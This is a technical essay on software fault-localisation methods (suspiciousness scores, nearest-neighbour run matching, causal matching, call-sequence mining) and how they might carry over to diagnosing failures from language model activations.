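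Yang, Zhu and colleagues collected 809 real bugs in Python programs. In 185 of them (23%), the faulty line had the same score as at least half of the lines that the tests ran, whichever scoring formula was used. One such formula, Ochiai, ranked the faulty line first in only 2.2% of these 185 cases, with ties counted against it. The 23% isn't an estimate for bugs in general, because the researchers deliberately chose faults that lie inside expressions and leave the program's structure unchanged.

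They got better results by recording values. A language model read each program and its tests and wrote checks on the values it should produce, and the researchers scored each check by how often failing and passing tests violated it. This ranked the faulty line first in 40.9% of the 185 cases, but a symptom could still score higher than the cause. In the softmax example, only the two failing tests violate the check that every output lies between 0 and 1, so it gets an Ochiai score of 1. All four tests violate the check on the faulty line, that no number is above zero after the subtraction, so it gets 0.71. Intervening on the program identified the faulty line as the cause, because correcting it made all four tests pass and changing the return line didn't.

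A record of a model's activations contains values, so two runs are less likely to have identical records than with lines of code. If two runs had all the same activations, their next-token scores would also be identical, and only random token selection could make the outputs differ. In practice, identical records usually mean that the researcher reduced the activations to active or inactive, or recorded only some components.

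Recording every value still wouldn't be enough to identify causes. Suppose two components, X and Y, have equal activations on every prompt. One model bases its answer on X and another on Y. Both models produce the same records and outputs, so any score computed from them is the same for both. But removing X changes the first model's answers and has no effect on the second's. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Unless there are strong restrictions on how the model might respond, records of activations and outputs don't determine the effect of changing the activations in a direction in which they never varied across the recorded prompts.

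When there are few prompts, most changes fall outside the range of the recorded activations. Guo and colleagues evaluated their method on groups of at most eleven similar prompts. The activations of eleven prompts can differ from one another in at most ten independent directions, while the model's state has thousands. In these tests, nearly all of the change an intervention made was typically outside the recorded range. More prompts would cover more directions, but components that always vary together would still be impossible to tell apart.

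Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first removal altered the model's state four times as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur. They also used a linear regression on the recorded activations to predict the effect of removing single features, across four pairings of a model with an SAE. When the removal had any effect, the predicted direction was right in only 17–35% of cases. This may be partly because the regression used only the last token position, so it predicted no change for features active elsewhere in the prompt.

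## What did nearest-neighbour matching and ordering add when tested on programs?

Comparing each failed prompt with a successful prompt about the same object would have removed the confounding in GPT-2 small. But a researcher can only match prompts this way after noticing that the object matters. In 2003, Renieris and Reiss proposed a way to choose the comparison without knowing what matters in the input. Their method takes one failed run, finds the successful run that executed the most similar code, and reports the difference between the two. They developed and tested it on ordinary programs.

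Earlier debugging tools chose which run to compare with the failing one by its input. To find year-2000 bugs with DYNADIFF, for example, a programmer ran a program twice, with the clock set first to the end of 1999 and then to the start of 2000. Any path through the code that appeared only in the second run was suspect. This works when the inputs differ in one obvious respect. But tcas, one of the programs Renieris and Reiss studied, simulates how an aircraft decides whether to climb or descend, and it takes 13 numbers as input. It isn't clear which other sets of 13 numbers count as similar, and even similar inputs can make a program take different paths.

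### Union, intersection and nearest neighbour

Renieris and Reiss recorded which basic blocks each run executed, a basic block being a piece of code that always executes as a unit. If *f* is the set of blocks in the failed run and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the sets in the successful runs, the three methods they compared produce these lists of suspicious blocks:

union model: report = *f* − (*s*₁ ∪ *s*₂ ∪ …)

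intersection model: report = (*s*₁ ∩ *s*₂ ∩ …) − *f*

nearest-neighbour model: report = *f* − *s*\*, where *s*\* is the successful run closest to *f*

The union model lists blocks that ran in the failure but in no success. The intersection model lists blocks that ran in every success but not in the failure. A single success that executes the faulty block removes it from the union model's report, so adding more successful tests can make the report worse. The nearest-neighbour model subtracts only the blocks that ran in the success most similar to the failure, so other successes can't remove the faulty block from its report.

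Suppose the failed run executed blocks 1, 2, 3 and 5, while one successful run executed 1, 2 and 3 and another executed 1, 4 and 5. The union model returns nothing, because every block in the failed run also ran in at least one success. The intersection model also returns nothing, because the only block common to both successes, block 1, also ran in the failed run. The nearest-neighbour model measures the distance between two runs as the number of blocks that ran in only one of them (the Hamming distance). The first success is at distance 1 and the second at distance 3, so the model subtracts the first from the failed run and returns block 5.

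The distance counts blocks that only one of the two runs executed, but the report lists only blocks that the failed run executed. A program that fails because it skipped a necessary block can therefore differ from its nearest success and still produce an empty report. In a language model, the same rule would miss failures caused by using a helpful component too little.

### Ranking blocks by how often they ran

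Whether a block ran is a crude record, so Renieris and Reiss also tried one based on how often it ran, which they called the permutation spectrum. They didn't compare the counts directly, because a loop can run 10 times in one run and 10,000 times in another just because the second input is longer. Instead, they sorted the blocks by their counts and kept only the resulting order. The counts in this table are invented, but the two rankings are from their own example:

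| Run | Count of *a* | Count of *b* | Count of *c* | Count of *d* | Ranking, fewest to most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | *a, b, c, d* |
| Success 2 | 1 | 30 | 500 | 10,000 | *a, b, c, d* |
| Failure | 1 | 20 | 5 | 10 | *a, c, d, b* |

Plain coverage is the same for all of these runs, since each executed all four blocks. Dividing each count by the run's total would exaggerate the difference between the successes, because block *a* ran once in both but its share would fall from 1/19 to 1/10,531. The blocks' ranking is identical in the two successes, but *b* moves from second place to last in the failure.

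This order is based on frequency, so it doesn't show whether *b* ran before or after *c*. It would therefore miss the reversal of K and L in the seven invented model runs if each was active equally often.

The distance between two rankings is the minimum number of steps needed to turn one into the other, and it depends on what counts as a step. Kendall's distance allows only swaps of adjacent items. Turning *a, b, c, d* into *a, c, d, b* takes two swaps, *b* with *c* and then *b* with *d*. Cayley's distance allows swaps of any two items, but this example still needs two. Ulam's distance allows moving one item to any position, so the distance is 1 because *b* can move straight to the end.

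Ulam's distance also has a simple formula:

Ulam's distance = number of items − length of the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both rankings

Here the longest such sequence is *a, c, d*, which gives 4 − 3 = 1. (Ulam's distance isn't always the smallest. Turning *a, b, c, d* into *d, b, c, a* takes one step under Cayley's distance, two under Ulam's and five under Kendall's.)

Renieris and Reiss chose Ulam's distance because a loop that runs more or fewer times than usual can move its block past several others in the ordering. The report lists the blocks that have to move, which in this example is only *b*. Under either of the other distances, the swaps would also involve *c* and *d*, whose counts were the same in the failure as in the first success.

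### The 2003 experiment

Renieris and Reiss used the Siemens suite, a collection of 132 faulty C programs that researchers commonly used to study testing. Each is a version of one of seven correct programs, 170 to 560 lines long, with a single fault added deliberately. Typical faults are a missing statement and a condition that is too strict or too lax. Renieris and Reiss labelled each run a success or a failure by comparing its output with the correct program's. Most runs succeeded, and one version failed on only 6 of its 4,072 inputs.

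They scored each report by how much of the program a programmer could leave unread. To do this, they represented the program as a graph that connects each expression to those it depends on, either because it uses their values or because they determine whether it runs. An imaginary programmer reads the places in the report first, then everything one step away in the graph, then everything two steps away, and stops on reaching the fault:

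score = 1 − (nodes read ÷ nodes in the graph)

If the report covers 4 of 200 nodes and the fault is among 26 others one step away, the programmer reads 30 nodes and the score is 85%. An empty report scores zero. The measure is optimistic because it assumes the programmer recognises the fault on sight.

After exclusions, 109 versions remained. The table shows how many of them had very low and very high scores:

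| Method | Score below 10% | Score of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 108 | 1 |
| Union | 101 | 6 |
| Nearest neighbour, plain coverage | 31 | 5 |
| Nearest neighbour, rankings | 19 | 18 |

The intersection model almost never works because most blocks run only under some condition, and at least one successful run skips each of them. The few blocks that run in every success usually run in the failures too. The model's one high score came from a program that crashed before saving its record, so the failed run seemed to have skipped everything. The union model located a few faults almost exactly and otherwise returned nothing.

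The nearest-neighbour model averaged 35% with plain coverage and 56% with rankings, a gain of 21 points. Elsewhere in the same paper, Renieris and Reiss give this average gain as 10 points, without explaining the discrepancy. Their published score distribution fits the larger figure.

### Did choosing the nearest run help?

The nearest-neighbour model might do better than the union model only because it subtracts one successful run instead of all of them. If so, any successful run would work as well as the nearest one. Renieris and Reiss tested this by comparing the score from the nearest successful run with the average score from all the successful runs.

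The nearest success did slightly worse than the average one with plain coverage, but 10 points better with rankings. The paper's explanation is that coverage allows too little variation between runs, so some other success always isolates the faulty line when compared with the failure. If so, a more detailed record should favour the nearest success. The result with rankings fits this, but two kinds of record are too few to establish a general rule.

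These figures also suggest that roughly half of the 21-point gain came from having a better record of each run, whichever successful run was used, and the other half from matching. The average successful run would have scored about 46% with rankings and a little over 35% with coverage. Activations are a far more detailed record than either, but only experiments on models can show whether matching on them works.

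### The failed runs left out

Renieris and Reiss found 2,888 collisions, in which a failed run had exactly the same coverage as a successful one. They excluded every failed run involved because all the coverage-based methods would produce an empty report for it, leaving nothing to compare.

Two of the 132 versions never failed a test, and this rule removed all the failed runs from 21 others. Eighteen of those 21 were among the 41 versions of tcas, the aircraft program. If the 21 had been scored zero, as an empty report is, the average for plain coverage would have been about 29% instead of 35%. Restoring the dropped runs in the other versions would have lowered it further. Neither published average measures how well the method works when a failure and a success share everything.

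Rankings reduced the number of collisions to 1,088. The other 1,800 (62%) involved runs that executed the same blocks but in different proportions. Renieris and Reiss left these runs out of the test of rankings too, so it isn't known how often those differences would have led a programmer to the fault.

For some programs, rankings can't help. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, applied nearest-neighbour matching to mid(), which finds the middle of three numbers. Its one failing run executes exactly the same lines as the nearest successful run, on the input 3, 3, 5, so the report is empty. Because mid() has no loops, both runs execute each line equally often, so rankings would also give an empty report.

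If the test 3, 3, 5 were missing, the nearest success would be 5, 3, 4, and the report would contain only the faulty line. So a closer match can be less useful than a more distant one. The ideal comparison is a success that resembles the failure in everything except the fault, but a difference at the fault adds to the distance between runs just as any other difference does.

### How the method compared with Tarantula

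Jones and Harrold also compared nearest-neighbour matching with Tarantula on the Siemens suite, and Tarantula did much better. It scored 90% or more on 55.7% of the faulty versions, compared with 16.5% for nearest-neighbour matching with rankings and 4.6% for nearest-neighbour matching with plain coverage.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Jones and Harrold, who had helped to devise Tarantula, tested it on 122 versions but took the nearest-neighbour results from the original 109. They also measured Tarantula's score in lines of code instead of graph nodes. These differences probably don't explain such a large gap. It more likely arises because Tarantula combines all the failed and successful runs, whereas nearest-neighbour matching uses one of each and depends heavily on which successful runs are available.

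The Siemens suite also favours Tarantula, which combines failures, because each program has only one fault and so all its failures have the same cause. Renieris and Reiss examined one failure at a time to avoid mixing failures with different causes, but the benefit of this could not be measured on this suite. A language model's failures are unlikely to have a single cause, so combining them may help less.

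### An objection about shared statements

Cellier and colleagues accept that nearest-neighbour matching is a good approach when executing the faulty statement always causes an error. They consider it insufficient when the same statement can lead to either failure or success, as is usual for a shared component.

With plain coverage, the objection holds whenever the nearest successful run also executed the faulty statement. Subtracting that run removes the statement from the report, leaving at best code close to it. Comparing rankings partly addresses the objection, because a block executed in both runs can still appear in the report if its rank changed. This doesn't help with programs like mid(), where the faulty line runs equally often in the failed run and its nearest successful run.

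Cellier and colleagues also see no reason to compare the failure with only one success, because several may be equally close to it. They prefer to arrange all the runs by the lines they share, so that a programmer can see every near neighbour at once. Renieris and Reiss averaged the scores when successes tied, which is reasonable for evaluating the method but doesn't tell a programmer which success to use.

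### Adding more kinds of information

The failure of mid() and its nearest success do differ in their values, since *y* is smaller than *x* in the failure and equal to it in the success. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2025), in *How Execution Features Relate to Failures*, tested whether information of this kind helps. They studied 310 bugs in 20 open-source Python projects and collected 17 types of information about each run, which they call execution features (unrelated to the features of a sparse autoencoder). They scored these features with Tarantula, Ochiai, D\* and two similar formulas. They did not match runs, so their study tests only the value of recording more about each run.

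Comparisons between two variables, such as *y* < *x*, had the strongest association with failure. The highest Tarantula score for each bug averaged 0.952 among comparisons and 0.930 among lines. Some of this small difference may be due to chance, because a program usually has many more possible comparisons than lines, and the top score in a larger group tends to be higher.

The same comparisons were much worse at locating the fault. Smytzek and colleagues ranked lines by Tarantula scores and measured how often a faulty line was among the first five. This happened 14.3% of the time with variable comparisons, 25.4% with executed lines and 25.9% with definition-use pairs, which link the place where a variable gets its value to a place that uses it. A comparison can describe exactly when a program fails without indicating where the fault is. Smytzek and colleagues recorded each comparison where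 a variable receives its value, which may be far from the faulty line.

Combining all 17 types reduced the share of code to read before reaching a faulty line from 10.1%, with executed lines alone, to 5.6%. However, the combination placed a faulty line among the first five in 21.2% of cases, slightly less often than executed lines alone.

Smytzek and colleagues also trained decision trees, which predict failure from a series of yes-or-no conditions, on the combined information. For the mid() example, the resulting rule predicts failure when the faulty line runs and *y* is less than *x*. Both conditions are needed because the program succeeds on 3, 3, 5, where the faulty line runs but *y* equals *x*, and on 3, 2, 1, where *y* is less than *x* but the faulty line doesn't run.

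## How should a failed output be matched with a successful one?

The best match for a failed run is a successful run that resembles it in everything that could have affected both the suspected component and the outcome. The two runs should be free to differ in anything the component could have changed. Renieris and Reiss took the most similar successful run. Statisticians match cases for a narrower purpose, to remove confounding.

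The table shows 100 invented runs, half of them on hard questions and half on easy ones.

| Questions | Failures with the component active | Failures with the component inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 24 of 40 runs | 6 of 10 runs |
| Easy | 1 of 10 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| All | 25 of 50 runs | 10 of 50 runs |

Runs with the component active fail 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But runs on hard questions fail 60% of the time and runs on easy ones 10%, whether or not the component is active. The gap arises because hard questions are more likely both to activate the component and to cause failures. It disappears if we pair each active run with an inactive one on an equally hard question.

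Diagnosis usually starts from the failures, but the same reasoning applies. On hard questions, the component was active in 80% of both the failures (24 of 30) and the successes (16 of 20).

### Balance and overlap

Balance means that runs with the component active and runs with it inactive have similar confounders. The invented runs lack balance because 80% of the active runs are on hard questions, compared with 20% of the inactive runs. Matching restores balance. Overlap means that each kind of run occurs both with the component active and with it inactive. If the component had been active on every hard question and on no easy one, matching couldn't separate its effect from the effect of difficulty.

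In *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*, Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2011) estimated whether a program statement causes failures by comparing tests that run it with tests that don't. They matched tests where the two groups were unbalanced, and imputed estimates of the missing outcomes where the groups lacked overlap. They report that both techniques made fault localisation more effective.

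A survey, *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022), classifies the method in two of the group's papers as exact matching. Exact matching only pairs runs that have identical confounders, so it doesn't need a graded distance. The main confounders are the earlier statements that determine whether the suspected statement executes. The group later found that it also had to account for statements that supply data to the suspected one. According to the survey, all 11 fault localisation studies with comparable evaluations found that causal methods helped on average. However, the survey also raises the possibility of publication bias, and most of the fault localisation papers it covers came from one group of coauthors.

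A small calculator program in *Inforence* (Feyzi and Parsa, 2017) shows how a lack of overlap can make a correct line look faulty. Given two numbers *a* and *b* and the operation code 3, the program should return the larger number. When *a* is larger, line 9 wrongly stores *b*, and line 15 returns the stored value. Line 6 performs an unrelated division and runs only when both numbers are positive, but the Ochiai suspiciousness score ranks it above line 9.

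To rule out line 6 as a cause, we need a run that executes lines 9 and 15 without it. None of the 12 tests does this, because all six failures execute all three lines and no success executes both 9 and 15. Adding a test with *a* = 8 and *b* = −3 would provide the missing run, since the program would return −3 instead of 8 without executing line 6.

Feature 17,491 in GPT-2 small has the same problem, because it was active on exactly the prompts that contained "the keys". If we match a failed prompt with a successful one and both contain "the keys", the feature is active in both, so it doesn't show up as a difference. It might still have made both more likely to fail, but matching can't test this, because the feature was never inactive on a prompt with "the keys".

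### Later work on programs

Matching discards runs that have no partner. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, kept all the runs and adjusted for confounders with a statistical model. Their tool, UniVal, examines each place where a program gives a variable a value or tests a condition. It trains a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict failure from that value and from the variables used to compute it. It then predicts how often the runs would have failed with other values:

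score = largest difference in average predicted failure between any two values

One example is a real bug in Google's Closure compiler, where a condition uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Only two of 6,050 tests failed. Ochiai and D\* gave the faulty condition the same score as 23 other items and ranked it 17th. UniVal ranked it first among the conditions and fifth overall, and ranked a correct loop condition that depends on it 18th.

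When Küçük and colleagues stopped adjusting the loop condition's score for the faulty condition, the loop condition rose to 14th and the faulty one fell to 16th. They attribute the change to confounding. However, the faulty condition's score fell from 0.086 to 0.005, even though each condition has a separate model and only the loop condition's model had changed. Some of the change may therefore be random variation between training runs.

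On 17 software projects, UniVal did worse than a rival technique in only 7 of 119 comparisons. Küçük and colleagues also studied 228 program versions with faulty conditions. When there was more imbalance between the runs where the condition was true and those where it was false, there tended to be more code to read before reaching the fault. UniVal usually required less reading than Ochiai even when the imbalance was large.

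UniVal still has an overlap problem, because the variables it adjusts for often fully determine the value whose effect it estimates. If a condition tests whether *x* is less than 10, no run can have *x* = 5 and the condition false. The model can only predict the outcome of such a run from runs with other values of *x*.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues avoid the guess by changing the code and repeating the failing test. The original run is then an almost perfect match for the altered one, since only the change separates them. But a large change can alter the outcome just by disabling much of the program, so they reduce the score for large changes and for changes that break other tests:

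score = responsibility × share of passing tests that still pass ÷ (1 + λ × size of the change)

The weight λ sets how much a change's size affects its score. A change scores 0.6 if its responsibility is 1, it leaves 90% of the passing tests intact, and λ × size is 0.5. Using the same set of code changes as earlier tools, the method ranked the faulty location first 16% more often than they did.

### Matching the seven invented runs

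In the seven invented runs from earlier, the failed run F1 has the order Q → T → K → L → E. Its closest match is P4, which has the same five components in the order Q → T → L → K → E. The topic marker T is active in both runs, so it doesn't distinguish them. The only difference is that F1 commits to an answer (K) before looking up the fact (L). F2 matches P4 in the same way.

F3 contains no T, so it pairs with P1 (P2 and P3 are equally close). Again, only the order of K and L differs. T had the highest Tarantula score, 0.727, but it doesn't distinguish the runs in any of the three pairs.

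The result for T depends heavily on P4. Without it, F1 and F2 would have to be matched with P1, and T would remain a possible cause. P4 is also paired with two failures, so the three pairs provide less evidence than three separate comparisons would.

### Matching on what the component changed

The most serious mistake is to match on something that the suspected component affects. Suppose T affects whether K or L comes first, and we want to know whether T causes failures. The model failed in two of the three runs with T (67%) and one of the four without it (25%). If we match runs on the order of K and L, this difference disappears, because every run with K first failed and every run with L first succeeded, with or without T.

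That would clear T if the order were a confounder, but T becomes active before both K and L and may make the model commit too early. K came first in two of the three runs with T and in only one of the four without it. If T has this effect, matching on the order hides T's contribution, because it compares only runs where the model committed too early, or only runs where it didn't. It is safer to match on what happened before the suspected component became active.

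In a transformer, "before" refers to both layers and tokens. If a researcher suspects a neuron in layer 10 because of its activation at token 30 of the prompt, they can match on activations from layers 1 to 9 at that token and from any layer at tokens 1 to 29, because the neuron's activation at token 30 can't affect them. The state after layer 10 at token 30 already includes the neuron's contribution, and later layers may have responded to it.

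If the neuron is suspected at every token, the later layers at earlier tokens are also unsafe, so only layers 1 to 9 are safe, and only within the prompt. Once the neuron has influenced a token that the model writes, that token passes through layer 1 and can affect everything computed from it.

A match on earlier activity can also be too close. A neuron's activation is a fixed function of its input state, so if that state is the same in two runs, the activation is too, leaving no difference to compare. A useful match shares plausible confounders with the failed run, such as the question's subject and difficulty, but still allows the neuron's activation to differ.

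Some earlier activations are not worth matching on. *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* describes a bias that arises from matching on a shared effect of two causes. Suppose that a pronoun in the prompt activates component C, which has no effect on the answer, and that a rare name makes the model fail. Pronouns and rare names each appear in half of 100 prompts, independently of each other. Runs therefore fail 50% of the time whether or not C is active.

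Suppose an early feature responds to either the pronoun or the rare name, so it is active in 75 runs. Of these, 25 of the 50 runs with C active fail, compared with all 25 runs with C inactive, because without the pronoun only a rare name could have activated the feature. Matching on this feature therefore makes C appear to prevent failures. To avoid this, a researcher needs some idea of which variables influence which others. For programs, much of that information comes from the code.

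### Finding a successful run

One option is to try single changes to the failed prompt until one makes the model succeed. *Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2020) does this for programs, because existing tests rarely include a failure and a success that are similar enough. In its example, a program that reads numbers fails on "0Xfade" but succeeds on "0xfade". The capital X therefore causes the failure, because the program's check for the prefix is incomplete. In an experiment, 37 developers identified the cause of a bug 86% of the time with the paper's tool and 80% of the time without it.

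The same approach can show that a word in a prompt matters. Replacing "the keys" with "a drink" would often let GPT-2 small succeed. But the replacement would change every component that responds to either phrase, including harmless ones, so this comparison identifies a cause in the prompt more readily than one inside the model. The replacement should also have the same number of tokens as the original, or later positions will no longer line up. Johnson and colleagues warn that even a one-character change can make a program follow an unrelated execution path, so they look for similarity in both the input and the execution.

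Another option is to compare the failure with the neuron activity typical of the correct answer. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) does this for small image classifiers. It records which neurons in a layer are on or off for many images and finds patterns shared by correctly classified images of each class. It then marks a neuron as suspicious if its state in a failure differs from the pattern for the correct class.

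In Usman and colleagues' toy network, correctly classified inputs of one class had one neuron off and its neighbour on, but a misclassified input had both on. Changing one weight turned the first neuron off and corrected the answer. Another misclassified input had the same on/off pattern as a nearby input that the network classified correctly, so comparing the two didn't identify a faulty neuron. They had to adjust a weight in the final layer instead.

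One method raised accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on networks trained on poisoned data, but by only 0.20 points on ordinary ones. A language model has no fixed pattern for "correct", since different questions need different facts. The closest equivalent is an average over successful answers to one type of question, but that average may differ from the failed run in many irrelevant ways.

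### Choosing a distance

When many recorded runs are available, a researcher can search them for the nearest successful one. The answer depends on how distance treats components with different ranges. A common choice divides each difference by the component's standard deviation *s* across runs:

distance² = [(*x*₁ − *y*₁) / *s*₁]² + [(*x*₂ − *y*₂) / *s*₂]² + … + [(*x*ₘ − *y*ₘ) / *s*ₘ]²

Here *x* and *y* are the activations in the two runs. Without this scaling, a component that ranges over hundreds would overwhelm one that ranges from 0 to 1. But scaling gives rare features a large influence. A mismatch counts as about 10 standard deviations for a feature that is 1 in 1% of runs and 0 in the rest, compared with 2 for a feature that is 1 in half the runs.

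This distance also overcounts correlated components. If 50 features respond to the word "keys", it counts the word 50 times. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this repetition by using the correlations between components. For example, if two components have a correlation of 0.9 and two runs differ by one standard deviation in each, the uncorrected distance is 1.41. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 if both components are higher in the same run, and 4.47 if one is higher and the other lower, because that combination is unusual.

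The correction needs a lot of data. For example, the 300 prompts in the GPT-2 study are too few to estimate all the correlations among 768 numbers in a form the formula can use, so a researcher would have to use fewer numbers or simplify the estimate.

Correlations also matter when checking for balance. *Mahalanobis balancing* (2022), which reweights groups instead of pairing cases, includes a simulation where two groups have the same mean and variance on every variable but very different relationships between the variables. Checking one variable at a time would miss this imbalance, which could explain a failure that depends on two components together.

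Feyzi and Parsa replaced the list of confounders with a single number, the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a statement runs given the confounders. For a model, it would be the probability that a component is active given earlier activity. Two runs with the same score may have little in common, such as a legal question and a recipe that both score 0.3. Matching such runs can be acceptable when estimating an average effect over many runs, but it explains a single failure poorly.

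Some failures have no close successful match under any reasonable distance measure. One can check for this by comparing a failed run's distance to its nearest success with the usual distance between a successful run and its nearest success. If the usual distance is 2 and the failed run's is 9, the pair probably differs in much besides the cause. Averaging over several partners makes the result depend less on one odd run, but the extra partners are even less similar to the failure. Feyzi and Parsa discarded unmatched runs. That is reasonable if the conclusions apply only to the remaining failures, but those may be easier to explain. For unmatched failures, it is better to create a closer success by changing the prompt.

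### Sampling the same prompt again

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt are not an ideal match when random token selection made one fail and the other succeed. An activation depends only on the current token and those before it, so the runs have the same activations until their tokens differ, apart from numerical noise caused by rounding. If both answers to a question about Australia begin "The capital is", and then one continues with "Canberra" and the other with "Sydney", comparing the activations up to that point reveals no difference that explains the error.

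The model therefore gave "Sydney" the same probability in both runs. One sample failed and the other succeeded because of the random draw, so nothing the model computed before the draw can explain the difference.

The earlier activations do explain the odds. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 and "Canberra" 0.7. It sometimes corrects itself or makes another mistake later, so 90% of answers that continue with "Sydney" fail, as do 10% of those that continue with "Canberra":

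P(failure) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

If changing an earlier component lowers the probability of "Sydney" to 0.1 and raises that of "Canberra" to 0.9, the chance of failure falls by 0.16, to 0.18. The component's original activation is therefore a cause of the failure rate, even though the component was equally active in the failed and successful samples. Subtracting one run from the other would rule it out as a cause.

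After the first different token, the activations can differ too, at first because the model is processing different text. For example, a feature for Sydney's harbour might be active only in the failed run, as a result of the mistake. Other components may affect whether the model detects and corrects the error. Comparing the two samples can suggest which components do this, but it can't distinguish them from components that only respond to the wrong word.

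When an answer is one token long, resampling leaves no internal difference to examine, because the samples are identical until the answer. Resampling also produces no successful output to compare if the model always gets the question wrong. The H-neuron study excluded questions with mixed results, so it had no pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. To find out why the model gives a wrong token a high probability, a researcher has to compare different prompts or change the activations directly.

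## What does comparing activation sequences add?

When we matched the seven invented runs, each failed run differed from its nearest success only in the order of K and L. While matching compares two runs at a time, a suspiciousness score can use all the runs at once, and it can capture order if it counts sequences of components instead of single ones. Researchers first tried this on programs, using sequences of calls to methods, which are named pieces of code that a program can run.

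### Sequences of method calls

Some bugs involve calls that are harmless on their own. A Java program that reads a file should close it afterwards. If it doesn't, the file stays open until Java's automatic clean-up calls finalize(), and a program that leaves too many files open will fail. Calls to read() and finalize() are normal, but finalize() straight after read() means the program never called close(). *Lightweight Defect Localization for Java* (Dallmeier, Lindig and Zeller, 2005) uses this example to argue for comparing sequences of calls.

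Their tool, AMPLE, slides a window of fixed length along a list of calls and keeps each distinct sequence. With a window of two, the list *abcabcdc* gives *ab, bc, ca, cd* and *dc*. The list *abcdcdca* gives the same five pairs, so a window of at least three is needed to tell the lists apart. AMPLE records each object in the program separately, because mixing the calls of several objects would create sequences that none of them produced. It then pools the sequences from all objects of the same class, meaning objects defined by the same code.

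AMPLE compares one failing run with *n* passing runs. A sequence that occurs in *k* of the passing runs gets this weight:

weight = 1 − *k*/*n*, if the sequence also occurs in the failing run

weight = *k*/*n*, if it doesn't

A class's score is the average weight of its sequences, so a sequence missing from the failure can count as much as an extra one. The nearest-neighbour report of Renieris and Reiss, by contrast, listed only extra code.

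In one test, Dallmeier and colleagues looked for a bug in the AspectJ compiler, which has 2,929 classes. They compared a failing run with a passing run, obtained by removing one line from the input. Coverage of the faulty class was the same in both runs, but one sequence of five calls from that class occurred only in the failing run. The two runs differed in 556 such sequences, and the faulty class ranked 10th among the 542 classes that ran.

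They also ran a controlled experiment on NanoXML, a small program with 33 known faults. They compared each of 386 failing runs with passing runs of the same version under the same test driver. With a window of eight calls, the faulty class ranked first in 36% of the test runs according to the preprint, or 39% according to the abstract of the published version. On average, 2.22 classes ranked above the faulty one, compared with 4.78 if the classes that ran were ordered randomly.

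Order accounts for only a small part of that improvement. A window of one call, which records which methods a class called but not their order, already reduced the average to 2.63. A window of two did slightly worse, at 2.75. Sequences consistently beat coverage only for the calls that a class received, although Dallmeier and colleagues claim that they always do. The calls that a class made were better at locating faults, but for those calls, sequences clearly beat coverage only with the window of eight.

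*On the Use of Sequence Mining within Spectrum Based Fault Localisation* (Laghari and Demeyer, 2018) tested call sequences on 346 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects. They recorded the calls that each method made and extracted ordered sequences within a window of eight calls, allowing gaps. They then gave each method the suspiciousness score of its highest-scoring sequence. The faulty method ranked first for 30% of the bugs, compared with 18% when they scored only whether each method ran.

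Those figures use the best of 47 scoring formulas for each approach, but the gain doesn't depend on that choice, since the share also rose with the Tarantula formula, from 17% to 28%. One of the five projects, Chart, showed no gain. The 12-point improvement also overstates the value of order, because the sequences record which methods each method called, and the ordinary scores don't include that information. To isolate the effect of order, Laghari and Demeyer would have had to compare their sequences with unordered sets of the same calls.

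### Scoring order in the invented runs

K becomes active before L in all three invented failures and in none of the four successes. Treating "K before L" as a single item gives AF = 3, NF = 0, AS = 0 and NS = 4:

Tarantula = (3/3) ÷ (3/3 + 0/4) = 1

Ochiai = 3 / √(3 × 3) = 1

D* is undefined for this pattern because the pattern occurs in every failure and no success, which makes the denominator zero. When K and L are scored individually, each gets 0.5 from Tarantula and 0.655 from Ochiai. Q, which only reads the question, gets the same scores.

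In practice, a researcher wouldn't know to look for K and L, and would have to score every sequence. The seven runs contain nine different windows of two neighbouring components:

| Window | Failures (of 3) | Successes (of 4) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K → L | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L → E | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T → K | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.816 |
| Q → K | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.577 |
| Q → T | 2 | 1 | 0.727 | 0.667 |
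| L → K | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| K → E | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q → L | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| T → L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four windows separate the outcomes completely. K → L and L → E occur in every failure and no success, while L → K and K → E occur in every success and no failure. All four result from K and L trading places. L → E has a perfect score only because the swap puts L next to E, so a researcher who relied on the table alone might investigate E unnecessarily.

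Allowing gaps removes this side effect. L comes somewhere before E in all seven runs, so that pair gets the same score as Q. Only "K before L" and its reverse still separate the outcomes. Allowing gaps also helps when an unrelated component becomes active between K and L in some runs, which would break up the window K → L.

### Which orders can vary in a transformer

The arrows in the invented runs stand for the order of token positions. For a component *C* and a threshold θ, the position that matters is the onset:

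onset of *C* = first token at which the activation of *C* exceeds θ

A model's layers run in a fixed order at each token, but a component can first become active at different tokens in different runs, so K can start before L in one run and after it in another.

This order limits what could have caused what. While the model reads the prompt, an activation can affect only later layers, and only at the same token or later ones. Suppose K is in layer 20 and becomes active at token 12, while L is in layer 5 and becomes active at token 14. L can't have affected K at token 12, because information never travels back to earlier tokens. K can't have affected L at token 14 either, because layer 5 runs before layer 20. The model could therefore have committed without the fact, but that commitment couldn't have interfered with the lookup. K can affect L only later, through a token the model writes.

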